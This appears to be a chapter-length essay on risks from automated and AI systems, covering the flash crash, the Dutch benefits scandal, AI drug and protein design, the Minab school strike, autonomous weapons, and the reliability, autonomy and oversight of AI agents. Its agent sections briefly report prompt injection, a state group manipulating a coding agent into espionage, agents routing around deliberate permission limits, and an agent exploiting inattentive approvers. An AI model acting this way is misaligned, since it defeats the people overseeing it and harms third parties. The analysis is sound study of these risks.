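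At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the contracts trade, paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. The selling program ran until 2:51, selling its remaining 40,000 or so contracts as the price rose.

The regulators gave the five-second pause in futures trading much of the credit for the market's recovery. But the pause triggers when prices are falling fastest, and a steep fall may be close to its end anyway. Individual shares provide better evidence that pauses help, because many had no such safeguard. In a second wave of trouble, traders withdrew from these shares, and some sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges afterwards cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per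 cent away from their earlier level. Later in May the SEC said it was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares.

The lasting loss was much smaller than the initial fall, because most prices recovered and the exchanges cancelled the worst trades. Investors still lost money if they sold during the fall at prices not quite bad enough for the exchanges to cancel the trade.

People still disagree about the cause. The joint report did not name the seller, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that many reports identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The firm said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt anything. The exchange's operator also objected to the emphasis on one order, and that objection has some support, since the program sold more contracts during the recovery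 than during the fall. Andrei Kirilenko, formerly the futures regulator's chief economist, and three colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that high-frequency traders did not start the fall but made it worse. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders he intended to cancel, including on May 6. He pleaded guilty the next year, though several economists doubt that his orders mattered much. Chilton wrote in 2010 that there was "no one culprit", and this still seems the best summary. In every account, programs from different firms were reacting to each other faster than people could follow.

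Unlike Knight's SMARS, which had a fault that a test could have found, the selling program on May 6 did what its instructions said, and testing it alone would probably have shown nothing wrong. It lacked a restriction on when it could run. On a calm day the same sale might have gone unnoticed, but news of a debt crisis in Europe had made traders nervous, and the program could not respond to that because its rule ignored price.

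### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A firm notices a trading fault within minutes because it is losing its own money, but the Dutch tax authority's treatment of parents went on for years because the losses fell on people with little power to complain.

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance and checks the claims later. From 2013, the tax authority used a program to choose which claims to check. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes it as a self-learning model that gave each claim a risk score. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring claims by hand, but the program gave them no reason for the scores. One factor in the score was whether the parent was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that using this factor was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling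 of nationality data.

Being selected for a check could be ruinous because of how the authority applied the law. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. Suppose a family had costs of €10,000, of which the state paid 90 per cent, and the parents could prove they had paid only €800 of their €1,000 share. Under a proportional rule, the authority would recognise costs of €9,800 and a benefit of €8,820, so the parents would repay €180. Under the rule the authority used, they had to repay all €9,000, fifty times as much. The authority also labelled many parents' conduct deliberate or grossly negligent, and then refused them ordinary payment plans.

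People made that rule, and the Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, upheld it for years until abandoning it in October 2019. Many of the worst cases did not depend on the risk score either. A special anti-fraud team investigated childcare agencies and treated all their customers as suspects. In 2014 it stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts.

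The program probably made the selection of parents more discriminatory than random checks would have been, and it did so across the whole country at little cost. It also made each decision look more objective than it was. But if the authority had kept the program and used a proportional rule, a wrongly flagged parent would usually have faced some paperwork and a small bill. Under the harsh rule, officials would still have ruined families without the program, though perhaps different ones. Nobody has published a count of the victims the score selected, so the harm can't be divided more exactly between the program and the rule.

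An official was supposed to review each score before making a decision, and parents could appeal. Neither safeguard worked, because officials had no explanation of the score to question and the courts accepted the rule. Parents, a lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL eventually exposed the problem. The government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and expects compensation to cost billions of euros. It can't restore the homes, jobs or marriages that some families lost.

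### Toxic molecules and biological design tools

The programs at Knight and the tax authority were connected to money. A program that only proposes molecules cannot act, but its output could help someone cause many deaths.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses machine learning to look for new drugs. Its software proposes molecules and predicts their properties, including toxicity, so that chemists can avoid the toxic ones. A Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak about how new technology might affect chemical weapons. To prepare, the company's researchers had the software look for toxic molecules instead. Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) that in less than six hours, on an ordinary company computer, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic.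 These included known nerve agents and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic.

The molecule-generating software was as narrow as before and arguably no more capable, but the researchers had changed what they asked it for. It still outputs only molecules, but there are far too many possible molecules for its builders to list the dangerous ones in advance, as they could with a spam filter's mistakes. Nobody was harmed, because the researchers made none of the molecules it generated and kept the list private.

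The experiment doesn't show how dangerous the molecules were, because the software's scores are predictions and may be wrong for molecules unlike those it learned from. Even if a design is accurate, most of the work remains. Someone has to make the substance without being poisoned, keep it stable and spread it, and the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts many of the ingredients. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, its own factory and millions of dollars, and used a nerve agent that was already well known. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands, far fewer deaths than it had hoped for. Better designs would not have solved its main problems. They could matter more to a government that already has the laboratories, or to anyone who wants a substance that isn't yet on a control list.

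Biological design tools, which propose proteins or stretches of DNA, raise a similar worry, but the worst case could be larger because a virus can spread by itself. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that existing tools could help to design simple things such as toxins. They also concluded that the tools could not design a new virus and that the data needed to train a tool to do so did not exist. Six months later, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked. These viruses can't infect people. The researchers started from a well-studied natural virus and left viruses of humans and other animals out of the training data. The gap the Academies described remains, but it is narrower than their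 report suggested.

Many companies that make DNA to order check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, and this is one of the main safeguards against misuse. Researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxic proteins so that the screening software often missed them. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers to improve it, and the new versions caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The researchers did not make the redesigned proteins, so how many would have been harmful is unknown.

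The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an assessment that found high potential for misuse in 23 per cent of the best-performing biological tools, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. This is an expert judgement rather than a record of harm. Another survey found that only 3 per cent of 375 tools had any safeguards. Openness helps ordinary research, but it removes a limit that narrow systems usually have, which is that their operator can shut them down. Knight could disconnect its own servers, but a developer who finds that a published model is dangerous can't recall the copies.

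The strongest reply to these concerns is that biological weapons remain hard to make and use, and no known attack has depended on one of these design tools. This is a good reason to think the present risk is low. It is a weaker reason to think the risk will stay low, because that depends on laboratory skill remaining scarce, which nothing in the tools ensures.

### Maven and the Minab school

Weapons remove the protection of weak means entirely. Even so, the deadliest recent case involves software that recommends targets and fires nothing.

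The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017, mainly for the narrow task of recognising objects in drone footage. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose and manage targets. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. After a month the total was 13,000.

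One of the sites they hit on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) puts the number of children killed at 123, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission that counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

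Reports largely agree that the original mistake was in the official database of targets, which still listed the school's site as military. The land had once belonged to an Iranian naval base, but the school had been behind its own wall since 2015, with separate entrances added soon afterwards, according to an analysis of satellite pictures carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool, but The Decoder reports that this tool was not linked to the database.

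Reports disagree about AI's role in the deadly strike on a school in Iran. According to Gizmodo, anonymous officials told The New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error probably was. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame the people who built the target lists before the war and missed changes in the photographs. Those sources think AI would have been unlikely to make that error. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* called AI's role in the strike unclear.

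Later accounts describe a larger role for Maven in the strike. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that officials familiar with an unpublished Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg about outdated intelligence, hurried targeting and heavy reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (International Business Times UK, 2026) adds that the military had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. EconoTimes quotes the retired general David Petraeus as saying he believes a human made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

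People failed to correct the database, and if Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven then passed the error on as a recommendation. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes a similar analysis, in which the cause was old data combined with a very fast process, not a language model. A system that analysed recent images might have detected the playground, but one that relied on the database would repeat the error, however capable it was at other tasks.

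It remains unknown whether people had less time to check this target because of Maven. The first day's pace of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't settle the question, because many people were working in parallel and, if Semafor's sources are right, analysts had prepared much of the list long before. Outsiders would need to know when Maven recommended the site, who reviewed it and what they saw. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published them by November 26.

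Maven is not a clear example of a narrow system either, because it reportedly also ran Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. Claude helped officers "identify points of interest", according to New York Times sources quoted by Futurism. The Decoder says Claude was embedded in the system that suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that Claude was not necessarily involved in the Minab strike. The US government has also said in court that it used Grok, xAI's model, for strikes on Iran, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026). The Minab strike is therefore poor evidence about the risks of narrow systems, though it is still fairly good evidence about the risks of speed and unchecked data.

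As in the Dutch case, human review failed to limit the harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give software that acts only through people a lower efficacy score, which is reasonable only if those people check its output. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that officers have very little time to review each target, and that because software now combines so much of the intelligence, "it is easy for design flaws to lead to outsized problems". Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thought that checking the result afterwards mattered more than whether a person or a machine decides. He said militaries don't get features that would prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

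Large mistakes of this kind also happen without AI. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators attributed the mistake to an overwhelmed crew. The loss at Minab could only have been prevented before the launch, because no pause or software update could limit it once the missiles had landed.

### Weapons that react to each other

By the usual definition, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. Maven does not fit this definition if a person approves each strike. Some older defensive systems do fit it, at least in certain modes, because missiles arrive too fast for people to aim at them. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide. The harm was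 limited to one aircraft, partly because the British had no system that would automatically fire back.

The larger fear is of two such systems facing each other. A harmless example from 2011 shows how simple programs can drive each other upwards. Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that two booksellers on Amazon wanted over a million dollars each for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price each day at 0.9983 times the other's. The second seller's program then set its own at 1.270589 times the first's. Each full round multiplied the prices by:

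0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The higher price rose by nearly 27 per cent a day, from about $2.2 million on April 8 to $23.7 million on April 18, when someone noticed and reset it. Neither program was faulty, and each rule made sense by itself. No one bought the book, so the error caused embarrassment but no other loss.

If two navies' drones followed rules such as "answer any attack with slightly more force", one false alarm could start a similar escalation in seconds instead of days. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's policy for such weapons, calls this a flash war in *Army of None* (2018). He points out that a stock exchange can pause trading, but no authority can pause a fight between two militaries. Each side would have to stop its own weapons while the other side's might still be firing.

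There is little evidence on whether autonomous weapons would escalate a conflict by accident, which is fortunate but makes the risk hard to judge. In a war game that the RAND Corporation ran for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended, but this was a single game with invented forces. Machines could also sometimes calm a crisis. A commander who loses a drone has no dead crew to avenge, and can more easily let the other side shoot first. Governments also have a strong interest in keeping control of their weapons. But they have an interest in firing before the enemy does too, and if waiting for a human means losing, each side has a reason to remove the human from the decision.

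Time for human judgment has mattered before. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had several minutes to assess the warning. He thought a real attack would involve many more missiles, so he reported a false alarm. He was right; the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. An automatic system acting on the same data would not have made that judgment unless a designer had foreseen the problem.

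Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Many want a treaty that bans those people cannot adequately control and regulates the rest. The United States and Russia have resisted a new binding treaty, and because the convention works by consensus, a single country can block a text. In late 2025, more than 150 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution calling for progress, but the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding agreement by 2026.

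The expert group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force yet. Even after a conference adopts a new protocol, it takes effect only six months after twenty states have agreed to be bound by it, and it binds only those that have agreed. Supporters of a ban could instead negotiate by majority outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. That would be quicker, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either of those treaties, and they are among the countries whose autonomous weapons would matter most.

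A ban on weapons that choose and attack targets on their own would probably not have covered the Minab strike if a human made the final decision. A rule about the quality of human control, such as a minimum review time or a duty to check how old the data is, would come closer to covering it, but countries would find it much harder to verify each other's compliance.

### What the cases share

Large losses in these cases came from high stakes, speed or reach. The earlier estimate for a fleet of cars, adapted to include speed, separates them:

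total loss ≈ actions per hour × hours until someone stops them × loss per action

Knight's program made 4 million unwanted trades before anyone stopped it, though each cost only about $115. The Dutch authority worked slowly, but it could choose from the whole country's claims and kept going for years. At Minab, a single wrong database entry was enough to cause great harm because the action was a missile strike. The formula assumes that losses add up, so it doesn't account for the flash crash, where each program's actions triggered more actions by the others.

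Intelligence doesn't appear in the formula, and most of these systems had little of it, so to that extent they support Weld. But these cases are well known because they went badly, so we can't tell from them how often fast or powerful systems cause trouble, or whether capability makes it more likely. Capability clearly mattered in the drug-design case, since software that was bad at predicting toxicity would have produced a useless list. At Minab, a more capable system might even have saved lives by noticing the playground. A more capable system would have done little for the Dutch parents, who had to repay everything because the authority, with the courts' approval, had interpreted the law as requiring full repayment.

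## What changes when a general-purpose system can act on its own?

Knight's trading program and the Dutch benefits model each did one kind of thing, either very fast or to a large number of people. An AI agent built on a general-purpose model may do something different at every step, and neither its builders nor its user can know every step in advance.

### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn one into an agent, a developer writes an ordinary program around it, often called a scaffold, which gives it tools and runs it in a loop. Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to cancel the software subscriptions that nobody uses:

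1. Goal: the scaffold sends the model the owner's request, a description of each tool and any standing instructions.
2. Plan: the model writes out what it will do, perhaps finding the bills, checking who has logged in lately and cancelling whatever is idle.
3. Tool call: the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a search of the firm's email for "invoice", and the scaffold carries it out.
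4. Result: the scaffold adds what the search returned to the text that the model reads.
5. Next step: the model reads the whole record so far and writes another tool call, changing the plan if something unexpected has turned up.

The last three steps repeat until the model writes a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost. Every action passes through the scaffold, so a developer can program the scaffold to block certain calls or wait for a person's approval.

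*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much of this program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's text. At the second, the model's answer decides which of two paths the program takes. At the third, the model chooses a tool and its inputs. At the fourth, a multi-step agent like the one in the example also controls whether the loop continues. At the top level, the model writes new code and runs it. The subscription agent would reach this level if it had no tool for reading one supplier's bills and wrote a script to do it.

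### Which limits weaken

The builders of a spam filter can list everything it can output, but the builders of an agent can list only its tools, not everything it might do with them. Ten tools already allow 10²⁰ different sequences of twenty calls, and a single tool that runs commands on a computer lets the agent do nearly everything the computer can do. Blocking the most dangerous commands helps, but whether a command does harm can depend on the circumstances. Deleting a file is harmless if it is a spare copy, but not if it is the only copy of a firm's accounts.

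Unlike a driverless shuttle, whose operating domain may end at a fence, an agent can operate wherever its permissions allow. Agents often work through a person's login or an access token, a string of characters that other software accepts as proof of permission. Most logins allow far more than any one task needs. The subscription agent has to read bills and cancel accounts, but the owner's login may also let it empty the mailbox or pay a supplier. An agent's domain can also grow without anyone intending it, for instance when a colleague shares a folder with the owner.

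AlphaGo could plan only in legal moves. A general-purpose agent that gets an error message looks for another way to reach its goal. Users usually want this, and if a website is down, the agent should try another. But some obstacles are deliberate, and a missing permission can look to the agent much like a broken website.

Agents also read text written by strangers, and a model can follow it as if it were instructions, as happened with voice assistants. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) cite a security firm's finding that invisible characters in a configuration file could steer what two popular coding tools wrote. An attacker can do this without access to the agent if they can change something it will read.

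People can switch an agent off, but they have to notice the trouble first, and stopping it doesn't restore what it has deleted or unsend an email. Making the agent wait for approval before each action, the default in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works well for short jobs but is slow for long ones. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each user request sets off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes over 100. If a person needs 15 seconds to understand an action, approving 100 of them takes 25 minutes, which the user could have spent doing some of the work. If one action in 500 is harmful, the user also has to review 499 good ones for every bad one, and people did this kind of watching badly in Mackworth's experiment and behind the wheel of supervised cars.

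### A hundred steps in a row

Without a person checking each step, an agent has to get long chains of actions right by itself. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that n steps all succeed is pⁿ:

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

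An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of finishing without one. So a small improvement in its success rate on each step, from 99 to 99.9 per cent, can turn an agent that usually fails at a long task into one that usually succeeds. Early agents did seem to have this problem with long tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that they often struggled more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

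Real agents don't follow the formula, because they can correct mistakes. When a coding agent runs its program and a test fails, the failure appears in the text it reads next, and it can try again. If an agent makes a mistake in 1 step out of 100 but notices and repairs nine-tenths of them, its chance of finishing 100 steps with no uncorrected mistakes rises from 37 to 90 per cent. To correct a mistake, an agent has to see it and be able to undo it. A coding agent can do both when a test fails, but an agent that emails the wrong customer may be able to do neither.

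Their mistakes are also not independent, since misreading the goal at the second step may spoil the next fifty. Suppose an agent still averages 1 mistake per 100 steps, but the mistakes come in bunches of five. About 82 per cent of 100-step runs then have no mistakes, compared with 37 per cent when the mistakes are independent. But each of the remaining runs contains at least five mistakes, and a user who has seen several clean runs may have stopped checking for them.

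There is some evidence that failures cluster by task in this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times. If every attempt were an independent coin toss, all six results would match on only about 3 per cent of tasks, but for GPT-5 they matched on about two-thirds. Running the agent again, or asking a second copy to check the first, therefore often won't help, because the copies tend to fail on the same tasks.

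### How long a task agents can finish

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run unattended. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. Time horizons here are for 50 per cent success unless stated otherwise.

In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, according to METR's full paper (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours that November, and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 by February 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March had decided that this was much too low. METR then ran out of hard tasks, and it warns that figures above 16 hours from that task set are unreliable. The 95 per cent range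 for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives results on a larger set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

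The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed earlier METR results to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The latest gains may also reflect more improvement than the early ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so a rise in a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 reflected less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

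METR's November results also include some tasks that need judgement rather than an answer a computer can check, and the models did worse on them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. However, the newest models were "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

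Ramez Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. Naam's estimate of the best horizon in September, at 80 per cent success, is 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure and 177 times Google's, which would put the companies' figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. Part of the gap may come from the estimate, which is based on a general index of AI capability instead of METR's direct measurements, and some of the tasks that staff set may have been impossible. Still, those problems would have to be enormous to explain a hundredfold gap, so agents are probably much less dependable at everyday work than the best-known chart suggests.

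None of these figures comes close to the reliability that a dangerous task needs. METR doesn't report a horizon at 99 per cent success, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Even a 1 per cent failure rate would be far too high for an agent with access to a company's only copy of its records. The tests also don't measure harm, so an agent that gives up halfway scores zero, the same as one that wipes the disk. Longer horizons affect risk mainly because users hand over longer jobs as agents get better at them, and then check in less often.

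### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. For example, a developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one do simple arithmetic all night on its own. The paper defines five levels of autonomy by what the user still has to do. The AI Agent Index used this scale to rate browser agents at levels 4 and 5.

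| Level | User's role | Who does what | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | Full control of the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, often in parallel | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Can comment, pause the work and request changes |
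| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Can approve or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

To show that capability need not change as autonomy increases, Feng and colleagues consider an agent with a fixed model and tools. At every level, the user asks it for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At level 1, the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises documents. At level 3, the agent asks what kind of report the user wants. At level 4, it picks a format and asks only for confirmation. At level 5, it gives the user a finished report.

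Level 4 is the hardest to judge, and it may be less safe than it looks. Feng and colleagues worry that bored users will approve whatever appears, and that an agent with aims of its own could exploit this. The agent also has to recognise which of its actions are consequential, and the user never sees the ones it misses. In Feng and colleagues' example, an agent that can earn money once its user clicks "approve" carries nearly the same risk as one that needs no click.

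They propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a company, issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent never exceeds that level. The outside body would run private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment.

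The renewal rule covers changes to an agent's surroundings as well as to its software, but it would be hard to follow. Companies update their models often, and users connect new services themselves, so a certificate might be out of date within weeks. Feng and colleagues suggest a fast procedure for minor changes, but a change that looks minor, such as a new access token, could matter more than a new model.

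The test Feng and colleagues suggest has a different weakness. It measures capability along with autonomy, which they set out to avoid. Testers would first run the agent with no help and call it level 5 if it reached a pass mark. If it failed, they would add more and more help from a user until it passed, and the kind of help it needed would set its level. An incapable agent that never consults anyone would fail the first round and get a lower level, even though it would act as independently in real use as a level 5 agent.

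Some risk managers already use the five levels. Liu and colleagues built them into a scheme for companies that assess their own agents. The scheme automatically rates an agent high-risk if it is at Level 5 or gets the top score on any of twelve other measures, including whether its actions can be undone and how many people a mistake would reach. Low scores on other measures can't offset a high one. This suits tail risk, because an agent that can irreversibly delete a company's data is dangerous even if it is harmless in the other eleven respects. Liu and colleagues illustrated the scheme with an example but did not test whether its ratings predict losses.

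### Which risks and benefits grow with autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues make the most direct case that risk increases with autonomy. They collected descriptions of agents from research papers, product pages, industry surveys and news articles, and grouped the claimed benefits and harms by values such as privacy and efficiency. They then considered how each benefit and harm would change as people gave up control.

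They conclude that inaccuracy and inconsistency do more damage at higher levels of autonomy, because one wrong output feeds into the next action. Breaches of privacy, safety and security become more likely, false information can spread more widely, and the system can more easily exceed the limits people set for it. Other problems, such as bias and environmental harm, come from the underlying model and exist at every level. Some benefits may also grow. A more autonomous agent can help more, save more time and find more relevant information, and it might make some situations fairer.

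They therefore argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. At lower levels of autonomy, a developer who controls the code can cut off the agent's contact with outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code could create a way to reach them that the developer never thought of.

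Feng and colleagues take a less absolute view, accepting that the risks of a level 5 agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think one could be justified in a sealed environment, or where the material is so complex that human intervention makes the result worse. The two groups also define autonomy differently. A coding agent that writes and runs scripts, but waits for approval each time, has the ability that worries Mitchell and colleagues most, yet it is at level 4 or lower on Feng's scale. Such agents are useful mostly because they can write and run code, so a ban would have to depend on the constraints around the code.

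Mitchell and colleagues compiled their list of risks by reasoning about existing writing, and did not measure how often any of them occurred. The list shows that an agent with more freedom has more ways to go wrong. Whether the average harm also grows depends on what the agent is connected to and how well it performs. An agent that makes fewer mistakes than its user might do less harm with more freedom.

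At least one of their predictions, that criminals could use agents to conduct automated attacks at scale, has come true. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code into spying on roughly 30 targets. Liu and colleagues report that the agent carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the attack by itself. They also wrote in early 2025 that technology companies were holding back from agents that buy things unaided, because an agent linked to a bank account could drain it, but Amazon introduced an automatic purchase option that November.

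### How much freedom people give agents

The largest study of what agents do in practice is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used Claude to assess a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person seemed to be involved in 73 per cent, and only 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls.

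Although only 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, a run of 100 actions would have about a 55 per cent chance of containing at least one if irreversible actions fell at random. But they must be concentrated in certain agents, since an agent that answers customers sends emails all day and one that tidies code may never send any. Most irreversible actions are harmless, because most emails are correct.

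Claude also rated each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the researchers averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. The two ratings often differed. Trading cryptocurrency averaged 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy. Few groups scored high on both. People may have kept closer control where they saw more danger, so this doesn't show that autonomy is safe. The ratings are also rough. For unsupervised trading with real money, 2.2 seems low, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

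A person seemed to be involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on the most complex. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step gets less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40 per cent.

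Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring and argues that regulators should not require approval of every action. That may be right, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The company also benefits from fewer rules about how people use its product. Interrupting requires a person to be watching when the mistake happens, whereas an approval prompt at least stops the agent until somebody responds.

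The best evidence that autonomy can grow without capability comes from how long Claude Code worked before stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so users' growing trust and product improvements probably account for some of it.

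All these percentages are uncertain. Claude did the scoring, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the customers' data by hand. In the checks they could make, Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so 73 per cent is an upper bound on what the records show. Some customers, though, may review an agent's work somewhere Anthropic can't see. The researchers sampled actions rather than agents, so long jobs with many steps count more heavily. Some of the most alarming actions were probably security tests. The sample also covers only Anthropic's customers, who may be more or less careful than other companies' customers.

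Anthropic's June study is newer and covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. When Claude also did most of the planning, it took about 16 actions per request, compared with 8 when the user kept control of the details. The share of sessions spent on fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while the share spent on running and configuring software rose from 14 to 21 per cent. An agent that operates live software can do more damage than one that edits a draft, so the agents' efficacy was probably rising along with their autonomy. The study leaves out sessions with no human participant, where agents have the most freedom. Anthropic says these make up a substantial share of activity.

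### Three agents that lost money or data

Nobody keeps a complete record of accidents involving AI agents like the one NHTSA has for driverless cars. The known cases are those a company or an angry customer chose to publicise, so they show how losses happen but not how often.

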